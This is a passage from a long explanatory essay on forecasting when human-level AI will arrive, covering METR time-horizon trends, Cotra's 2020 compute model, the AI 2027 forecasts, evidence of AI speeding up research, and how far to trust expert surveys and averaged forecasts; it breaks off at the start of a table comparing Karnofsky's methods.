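METR has struggled to make tasks long enough for the latest models. It considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its previous, expanded set of tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described that set as nearly used up by February. *We're Actually Running Out of Benchmarks to Upper Bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks.

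METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR treats each estimate as exact, even when few people tried the task or nobody finished it. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates were all too high or all too low. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would move a forecast by only about four months.

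A more basic problem is that equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The scale was fairly regular beyond 30 minutes, but it could become irregular again for tasks longer than any yet tested.

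Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI avoids this problem. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a unit of AI ability that always represents the same improvement. If so, a smooth exponential curve could come partly from the choice of unit. Forecasters can still use the curve to predict the next measurement, but they need another argument to connect that measurement to human-level AI.

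Measuring how much AI speeds up people's work has also become harder, but for a different reason. METR had been running a randomised trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without. By early 2026, some developers were refusing to take part, or leaving out tasks on which they expected AI to help, so the results probably understated its effect. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports METR's pilot of another method, in which everyone used AI but was randomly assigned an older or a newer model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on that one task.

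### More practice and quicker feedback

METR published time horizons for about twenty models between April 2025 and May 2026, and each release gave forecasters another chance to test their predictions. The releases are far from independent, but they are much closer to a repeated task than anything forecasters had in 2012.

Forecasters can now learn of a mistake within weeks. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Soon afterwards, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that her January forecast was too low but not far off, although the tasks had changed.

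Fast feedback can still be hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how analysts came to expect slower progress after studying "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving the models more time to think, and companies couldn't repeat that gain without many more chips. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, from early 2026, likewise forecast that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing on training by trial and error. METR's November figures show no sign of the slowdown yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth per year.

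People who forecast human-level AI itself can get earlier feedback by also predicting what should happen along the way. Anthropic had predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of about 6%. It credited the company for making a prediction, but said that intermediate ones would have helped too. It then described what progress to expect if the prediction was on course, so that readers could judge it before 2027.

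These developments have made feedback mostly favourable for forecasts of the next year's models. But a forecaster who correctly predicts the horizon still learns nothing about how long a horizon human-level AI would need.

### Cotra's model of 2020

Muehlhauser complained in 2016 that virtually no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to identify the number they disagreed about. He sometimes persuaded people to change their minds about one part of their reasoning, but they rarely changed their forecast date, which suggested that the date had never depended on that part.

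In 2020 Cotra, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, published a forecast whose parts did determine the date. Earlier forecasters had asked when a computer would match the brain. She asked when somebody could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and divided the question into four:

- How much computation would it take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020?
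- How quickly will better methods reduce that amount?
- How quickly will computation get cheaper?
- How much will anyone be willing to spend on training one AI?

The last three estimates give the amount of training that someone could afford in each year, adjusted for better methods. The forecast date is the year when that amount exceeds the first estimate. Cotra's median was around 2050.

The first estimate was the most speculative. Cotra based it on several biological "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. If the amount of computation that is affordable grows tenfold every three years, the highest anchor gives a date 51 years later than the lowest. Cotra used her own judgment to assign each anchor a probability.

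Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the method in 2021, arguing that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computation one needs is no guide to how much the other needs. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, replied that the method didn't require AI to work like a brain. He valued it mainly as a rough limit on how long AI was likely to take.

One of the other estimates could be checked within a few years. Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two to three years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement by a factor of 16, and halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. A later discussion of the model on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, had the heading "Mis-estimating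 one parameter can ruin the whole project." Models like this do have that weakness, but other people could find the mistake because Cotra had stated her assumption instead of only predicting 2050.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she attributed the change largely to more thinking and conversation "rather than updates from events in the world", and found it suspicious that she had moved in the same direction as general opinion. Dividing the forecast into parts made it easier to criticise, but gave her little feedback from events in the first two years.

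### The AI 2027 models

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, could start from METR's horizons instead of the brain. One of the forecasting methods published with it estimated the current horizon, how fast it was doubling and how long it would have to be before AI could replace the best programmers. The forecast also allowed for AI speeding up research before then.

They put substantial weight on the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal objected that this assumption almost guarantees an early date. If the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many doublings take *T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T* months. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, almost regardless of where it starts.

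Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but defended the idea of accelerating growth. A machine that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no upper limit on its horizon. If such a machine is possible, steady doubling can't describe the whole path to it.

In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for GPT-5, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another reader replied that, on the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, this horizon would reach four hours by the end of the year, and called the result strong evidence against that curve.

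The forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and by April it was mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the earlier date partly to data. New models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement could show whether that cut was right, but at four months per doubling it alone makes the date about six months earlier.

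In August Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that relying on the horizon had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, meaning how many times as fast engineers work with AI. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how long that gain takes to double. They give the uplift method the most weight because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an automated coder would provide, although uplift is harder to measure than the horizon.

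Anyone can now open the model online, change an assumption and see the new date. The model applies a person's assumptions consistently, as Goldberg's formulas did for the clinicians, but nobody can test it against past cases because human-level AI has not yet arrived. AI forecasting has therefore gained decision aids and decomposition, but it still lacks the kind of record that made Goldberg's formulas trustworthy.

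### From 27 hours to a year's work

A simple extrapolation shows which parts of a forecast the new measurements improve. To go from 27 hours to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours), the horizon must double about 2.6 times. That would take about 9 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 18 months at the older pace of every 7 months. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take about 6.2 doublings.

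Some people will want a success rate above 50%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, so if that ratio holds, reaching a given horizon at 80% reliability takes about 2.5 more doublings than reaching it at 50%.

Others will want the horizon measured on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from models' test scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which adds another five doublings, and 41 times as long as Google's.

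| What AI must be able to do | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month, half the time | 2.6 | 9 months (August 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) |
| A work-year, half the time | 6.2 | 22 months (September 2028) | 43 months (June 2030) |
| A work-year, 80% of the time | 8.7 | 31 months (June 2029) | 61 months (December 2031) |
| A work-year of real research, 80% of the time | 13.7 | 49 months (December 2030) | 96 months (November 2034) |

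The dates run from 2027 to 2034, a much narrower range than the fifty-year gaps of 2012. New measurements will soon show which pace is closer, but not which row, if any, describes human-level AI. Someone who thinks human-level AI also requires good judgment about which problems to work on, or skill with people, could reject the whole table. The last row also assumes that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on tests, but Naam found that the gap between the two was growing.

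### Does practice on short forecasts help with long ones?

The main objection to this progress is that forecasters are practising the wrong task. Someone may get very good at predicting next year's test scores and still have no skill at predicting human-level AI, just as a financial analyst can value a company but can't predict its share price. The near-term forecasts scored so far provide no evidence that the first skill carries over to the second.

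The objection is stronger if AI improves mainly at what tests can measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November report also included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

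Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

There is some evidence on the other side. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons differed between fields at any given time. Its November report also found that models were improving on the tasks that are hard to score. If every ability is growing exponentially and some are years behind others, a forecaster can extend each trend separately. The forecaster would still have to identify which necessary ability will reach human level last, because that ability determines when human-level AI arrives.

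Another reply to the objection is that forecasters no longer have to look as far ahead. In 2012 they had to predict several decades of research that would use methods nobody had invented. If human-level AI is now five years away, technology forecasts have a reasonable record over that range, and most of the necessary methods may already exist.

But this reply assumes that human-level AI is near, which is part of what the forecast is supposed to establish. The superforecaster who expects it in 2047 is still making a 20-year forecast. AI has gained many abilities since 2012, so it is closer to human level, but nobody knows what fraction of the gap has closed.

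At least one long-range forecast has proved correct. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that ten years would not be enough to produce a machine that could do 95% of occupations as well as the typical person paid to do them. Ten years have passed, and no machine can do this. He admitted relying on little more than intuition, noting for instance that no single AI system could yet beat the whole library of Atari games. His 70% range was 10 to 120 years, which is so wide that this success is weak evidence of his skill.

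### When AI speeds up its own development

A trend is most useful if its causes stay the same. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's November figure is about 110 days. If AI now does part of the research, each improvement can make the next one come sooner, and a forecaster has to predict how the rate will change.

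METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

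The forecasters who missed had a detailed model, frequent feedback and a target only three months away. Their error may reflect the difficulty of measuring the speed-up more than their forecasting ability, because METR's estimate is itself very uncertain. In response, they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate and tried several simpler extrapolations. Most of these methods gave dates in 2027 for AI that could replace the best human researchers, and one gave mid-2028. The methods are less independent than their number suggests, because most assume that the recent acceleration is real and will continue.

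A changing rate matters more for distant targets. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a work-year is 17 months away, and if each takes 10% more, it is 29 months away. For the last row of the table, at 13.7 doublings, the figures are 28 and 97 months. This uncertainty has fairly little effect on forecasts for the next year or so, but it may matter much more for forecasts of human-level AI.

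Outsiders also can't see much of the evidence. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR saw the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had access were unsure how to interpret much of it. As companies keep more of the important evidence private, the public loses some of the objective measurement gained since 2012.

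The forecasts could also change what happens. Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they published it with a call for companies to pause. If the companies agree, human-level AI will arrive later than forecast, and nobody will find out whether the date would have been right without a pause.

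## How far should anyone defer to expert surveys?

Deferring to experts means adopting their judgment because they hold it, without assessing their reasons. Most of us rightly defer to a pharmacist about doses. As with doses, few people can assess the arguments about AI timelines for themselves. Someone who reads that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047 can adopt that date, ignore it, or combine it with other evidence to form their own estimate.

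### Missing conditions and missing knowledge

AI researchers may know something about when human-level AI will arrive, even though forecasting it still lacks several of Shanteau's conditions. Those conditions describe how people become skilled through practice, and people can know things that bear on a date without having practised predicting it. For example, an engineer who has never seen a bridge fall can still say that one with badly corroded cables is more likely to fall this decade than a new one.

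AI researchers know what current systems fail at, what it costs to train them and which methods have stopped improving. This knowledge may not be enough to produce a good median date, but researchers can use it to judge some dates much less likely than others. The nuclear proliferation specialists in Tetlock's study had no feedback on 25-year forecasts either, but their knowledge of the causes of proliferation helped them.

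The missing conditions give us most reason to doubt unaided intuition, such as the year that first comes to mind when an expert fills in a survey. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that where experts judge badly, we can ask them to design a simple model and use its predictions instead of theirs. This draws on the experts' knowledge of the causes without relying on their intuition for the answer.

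Surveys mostly collect intuitive answers. According to Grace, only about 10% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This suggests that most respondents had not spent long on the subject before they gave a date, although the question wasn't about dates.

### Who else is there to ask?

People who defer less to experts have to rely more on other sources of judgment, and the usual alternatives also fail Shanteau's conditions. A journalist, a sceptical professor in another field and the reader have had no more feedback on forecasts of human-level AI than an AI researcher has. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that all the problems with expert judgment apply equally to non-experts, who also lack the training that might give experts some insight.

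Armstrong said in his 2012 talk, "Your guess is probably as good as an expert's, which is bad." The first half of that remark relied on a comparison between experts and non-experts that Grace later traced to a misread column. Nobody has replaced it with a valid comparison, so we don't know how much better an AI researcher's prediction is than a non-expert's, if it is better at all, though nothing in Shanteau's list suggests that it is worse.

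Sceptics need to meet the same standard. A person who says that human-level AI is certainly more than fifty years away is making a confident timeline forecast. Anyone who argues that experts can't predict when it will arrive, so it won't arrive soon, is failing to apply Shanteau's conditions to their own forecast.

A non-expert can still make a good forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues would judge it only on its argument, because a non-expert lacks the experience that may justify a step an expert skips. They recommend reading a non-expert's forecast without knowing who wrote it, because admiring someone tends to make people think better of everything that person says. A reader who already knows the author can imagine instead that the forecast came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, an American terrorist. If it seems more convincing from one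 of them than from another, the reader is responding to the author rather than the argument.

### What averaging removes

A group of experts can give a useful forecast even if its members are poor forecasters individually. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, explains this with the idea of bracketing, which means that the predictions fall on both sides of the truth, so their errors partly cancel. Suppose two experts predict human-level AI in 2030 and 2060, and it arrives in 2040. They are off by 10 and 20 years, or 15 on average, but the average of their dates is 2045, which is off by only 5. If they had predicted 2050 and 2060, both too late, the average date would be 2055, off by 15 years, the same as their average error. The error of the average date is therefore never larger than the experts' average error, and it is smaller whenever some experts guess too early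 and others too late.

With many forecasters, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

- *b* is the bias, the number of years by which forecasters of this kind tend to be too early or too late.
- σ (sigma) is the typical size of one forecaster's error around that tendency.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error.
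- *n* is the number of forecasters.

The part after *b*² is the variance of an average. It comes from adding *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *n*². Its square root is the noise in the average, in years.

We can set σ to 26 years, the spread of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied. With the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", the noise is 3.3 years if errors are independent and 18.5 years if ρ is 0.5. The next table compares these figures with those for a survey as large as the one in 2023.

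| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Noise with 62 forecasters | Noise with 2,778 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 0.1 | 8.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 0.5 | 18.5 years | 18.4 years |

Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that differs between people. If errors are independent, the larger survey is far better. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, more than 2,700 extra respondents reduce the noise by less than two months. The average of *n* forecasts is as noisy as the average of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, either group's average is about as noisy as that of two independent people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which deals with the same problem in groups of AI models, credits this idea to work by Kish in 1965.

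Even 18.5 years may be too low an estimate of the noise in the average, because an error that everyone shares doesn't widen the 26-year spread between people's dates. If ρ is 0.5, that spread implies a full σ of about 37 years for one forecaster and noise of about 26 years in the average.

Nobody knows the true value of ρ for AI timelines, because measuring it would take many forecasts of this kind that have already come due. It is surely above zero. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same systems and were surprised by ChatGPT in the same month. The wording of a survey also creates a shared error. When AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead of years, the date for machines that can do every task moved 17 years later. Inviting ten times as many people would not have closed that gap. (The formula is for a mean, but an error that shifts everyone's answer by ten years shifts the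 median by ten years too.)

Surveying more people does not reduce the bias, *b*. A popular explanation of why crowds do well is that individual guesses scatter evenly around the truth, so that *b* is zero. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found this to be false in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. Economic forecasters were biased even though they soon learn how their predictions turned out, so it would be odd to assume that AI researchers, who lack that feedback, have no bias in their dates.

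*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) warns that people who see each other's predictions give more correlated ones, which can make the group less accurate. But participants in Burgman's workshops generally improved after discussion. When AI forecasters' dates move closer together, the forecasters may therefore have learned something, or they may only have been influenced by each other's predictions.

### Weak evidence, or none?

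Armstrong and Sotala wanted forecasters to widen their ranges but left open how much a survey should count. Muehlhauser was more explicit, answering "Very little" to the question of what we know about the timing of human-level AI. He thought surveys and hardware trends weakly suggested that it would probably arrive during the twenty-first century.

He gave surveys some weight because they could have come out differently. AI scientists might have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away, but they didn't. To improve surveys, he proposed asking the most-cited AI scientists the same questions every three to five years. He also proposed a structured exchange between people who had studied timelines for a long time and AI scientists who hadn't but who had given very different answers.

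In October 2025 Grace, who has run the AI Impacts survey four times, listed inconsistent and unreliable predictions among its most serious limitations and called the numbers rough estimates. She would rather people responded to them by urgently analysing the issue than by acting on the exact figures.

Grace's main defence of surveys is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing what the technology will do, usually without saying so. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. This is a good argument against ignoring surveys, but a weaker one for preferring them to a model with stated assumptions. Grace agrees that trustworthy models are better where they exist.

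A survey is also good evidence about what researchers think, however poor their predictions are. Grace gives the example of the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity, which the survey disproved. The survey also disproved the claim that no serious researcher expects human-level AI soon. Anyone who was unconcerned because they believed such a claim has lost that reason, even if the researchers turn out to be wrong.

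### Karnofsky: there is no field to defer to

Holden Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had built her model, when he raised a more basic difficulty in *AI Timelines* (2021). No academic field had taken up the question of when "transformative AI" would arrive, and no job or credential made anyone an expert on all the subjects the question drew on. By "transformative AI" he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and forecasting it drew on AI, neuroscience, the economics of growth, history and the philosophy of probability.

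He particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He compared this to asking solar power or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know part of what matters, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting its effects. He thought this kind of forecasting was closer to predicting an election than to political science.

Karnofsky therefore considered the AI Impacts survey alongside several other methods and estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A later critique, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, found these numbers reasonable given the technical reports behind them. It also found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the Open Philanthropy reports. Still, as Karnofsky disclosed, many of the reports came from the organisation he helped to run, so their errors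 may be correlated too.

He had some sympathy for readers who found the discussion small, homogeneous and insular and wanted to wait for a mature field with hundreds of experts, but he gave three reasons not to wait. Transformative AI might arrive first, much as COVID-19 spread while institutions were still adjusting to it. Critics are more likely to find the flaw in a hypothesis if people take it seriously. And someone who always insists on expert consensus will never be early to notice anything important. These are reasons to act on an uncertain forecast, but they don't make it more accurate, so a reader could accept all three and still think that 50% by 2060 was badly wrong.

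Something like a field has developed since then, with standing panels, regular measurements and full-time AI forecasters. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's April 2026 review, still calls the forecasting infrastructure immature, in part because few forecasts have resolved and nobody independently validates the influential models. It adds that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

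### Narayanan and Kapoor: probabilities and public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached the harshest verdict on expert surveys. They wrote that "simply surveying a bunch of researchers and presenting aggregate numbers" is misinformative, and that policymakers should ignore the results. They were discussing the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but much, though not all, of their argument would also apply to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

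They start from the principle that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. A forecaster can justify a probability in one of three ways:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from how often small ones do.
- **A record.** The forecaster can ask for trust on the strength of earlier predictions that came true.

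Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event is similar enough to extinction to base a forecast on, that no theory covers it, and that a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first one score better. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

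The argument about tiny risks doesn't apply to timelines. Disagreements about human-level AI are often about whether its chance of arriving by some date is nearer to 30% or 70%, and a few dozen independent forecasts are enough to reveal errors of that size. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting AI milestones is more achievable, and that a good record on some milestones is evidence about forecasts of others. Human-level AI is an awkward case because it is a milestone, but one that will happen only once.

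Their objection to averaging applies fully to forecasts of dates. They point out that combining forecasts may not help if most forecasters share the same biases, which corresponds to a large *b* or ρ in the formula. They suspect that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their time among others who believe it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let us find out who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can be used alongside scenario planning. A reader of the original essay objected that if the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to support the essay's claim that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader agreed that policies should still be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should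 also be helpful if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That principle concerns what governments may do and doesn't affect which dates are likely. They also limit their case to public policy and don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts. A student choosing a degree can consult a survey without violating their principle.

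They have since made forecasts of their own. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes what they regard as the median outcome. It gives no probabilities, but it makes predictions that could show whether AI is behaving as they expect. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself and to build society's resilience to surprises. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns institutions against "the false comfort of prediction".

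### Deferring to the disagreement

One can also defer to experts as a group without adopting anyone's date, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026). Well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years, and they draw on knowledge from different fields that no one person can fully judge. Like Armstrong in 2012, Ord thinks this rules out being nearly sure of a narrow range. He recommends a broad distribution, and suggests that a mix of the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 would be a reasonable choice. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

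A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and didn't think that deferring to other experts lengthened this timeline much.

Ord's argument is strongest for people who can't tell why the experts disagree. Someone who has read a forecaster's model and found a mistake in it has reason to give that forecaster less weight. But that person should allow for mistakes in their own reasoning that others would spot, and each side of this debate has many intelligent people who think they have found the other side's mistake.

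### How to read a survey

Before deferring to a forecast, it helps to check how it defines human-level AI. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure on that definition. But they thought such exams were such a poor measure of real work that the forecast didn't mean much for policy.

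Metaculus also has a question that uses a four-part definition of artificial general intelligence. In February 2026, its forecasters gave a 50% chance that such a system would arrive by 2033. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it requires skill with robots, and too lax because a machine could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

It also helps to compare results across question wordings. AI Impacts randomly varied the wording of its questions and got dates that differed by decades, so its readers can see how unstable the answers are. Most polls look more consistent only because they use one wording, and it is safest to assume that another would have moved the date by ten years or more.

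The median should be reported with the spread. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the forecast curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, instead of the median alone, and showing how much the experts disagreed. His pooled forecast gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of the experts gave answers ranging from 1% to 60%. A reader who sees only "20% by 2048" might think the experts agreed on that figure.

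An individual's forecast can mislead in the same way. Ord describes Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. If he summed this up as "four years", most listeners would think he meant between three and five.

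The method of averaging matters when some answers are extreme. Adamczewski gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the average falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, gives a probability that falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. It is the better method if the expert has good grounds for such a low number. If the expert is overconfident, the ordinary average is better, so anyone who doubts that forecasters are calibrated has some reason to prefer it.

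How far to defer to a survey also depends on who answered it. Besides a good record and testable claims, Armstrong and colleagues look for close contact with empirical evidence and a lack of theoretical rigidity. But it would be a mistake to rely on these signs too heavily, because in their own case studies the Dartmouth organisers were less reliable than Dreyfus, even though they should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure.

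A track record is also slow to build and hard to apply. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to find out which of its panelists best predicted test scores and what those people believe about other topics. That is worth doing, but accuracy on near-term questions has so far not distinguished people who expect human-level AI early from those who expect it late.

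A more immediate advantage of a stated model is that an outsider who can't judge the final date may be able to judge one of the model's parts, as Epoch AI did with Cotra's assumption about how fast methods improve. Written reasons offer some of the same benefit. One reader of *Introducing LEAP* doubted that the experts were calibrated well enough for their timelines to be very informative, but especially valued the summaries of their reasoning.

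### Mixing a survey with a trend

Expert surveys should be weighed alongside other sources. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to company leaders, published AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters and two groups of superforecasters, and finds a different weakness in each. Leaders have seen the next generation of AI but have a commercial interest in promoting it. Published researchers understand the technology, but in 2022 they thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. Superforecasters have track records, but not on questions like this one.

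Suppose a survey gives a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while a model that extends recent trends gives 70%. If the survey gets weight *w* and the model gets the rest, the combined probability is

*w* × 30% + (1 − *w*) × 70%

| Weight on the survey | Weight on the trend model | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 38% |

Nobody can calculate how much weight to give the survey and the model, since neither has a track record on human-level AI. But the weight often doesn't matter. For example, a government might be able to fund a programme now that will save it £100 million if human-level AI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth funding if the probability of arrival by 2035 is higher than the programme's cost divided by £100 million, so the weight matters only if changing it would move the probability across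 that threshold.

If the programme costs £10 million, the probability only has to exceed 10%, and every probability in the table is far above that. If it costs £80 million, none is high enough. If it costs £45 million, the government should go ahead only if it gives the survey a weight below 0.625, which includes the table's 0.2 and 0.5 but not 0.8. So how far to trust the survey affects the decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the two estimates, here 30% and 70%.

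Many precautions are worth taking even when the danger is unlikely. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. It would be absurd to board it because the experts had reached no consensus. The share of experts who believe something isn't the same as its probability, but even someone who gives the pessimists only a one-in-ten chance of being right should stay on the ground.

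Two people who assign the same probability may also have different thresholds for acting on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. It recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners already plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

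The review also recommends choosing in advance what evidence would change the plan. In one of its examples, anyone assuming a long timeline should reconsider once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November is between three and four working days, so AI has not yet clearly reached that threshold. A government that sets a trigger like this can delay part of its spending without simply hoping that the timeline is long.

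Combining sources makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Muehlhauser found it interesting that hardware trends and expert opinion gave such similar dates, but warned that the experts had probably seen the trends. Experts today have probably seen METR's time horizons too. If a survey and a trend model agree because the respondents had all looked at the trend, their agreement should add little confidence.

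### Distrust does not favour later dates

A person who gives the survey less weight has to give more weight to another estimate, and their forecast moves towards that estimate. In the example, cutting the survey's weight from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 38% to 62%. The same cut would have lowered the chance if the other estimate had been lower than the survey's.

Karnofsky compared three methods in 2021 that show this with real numbers:

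| Method | By 2036 | By about 2060 | By 2100 |
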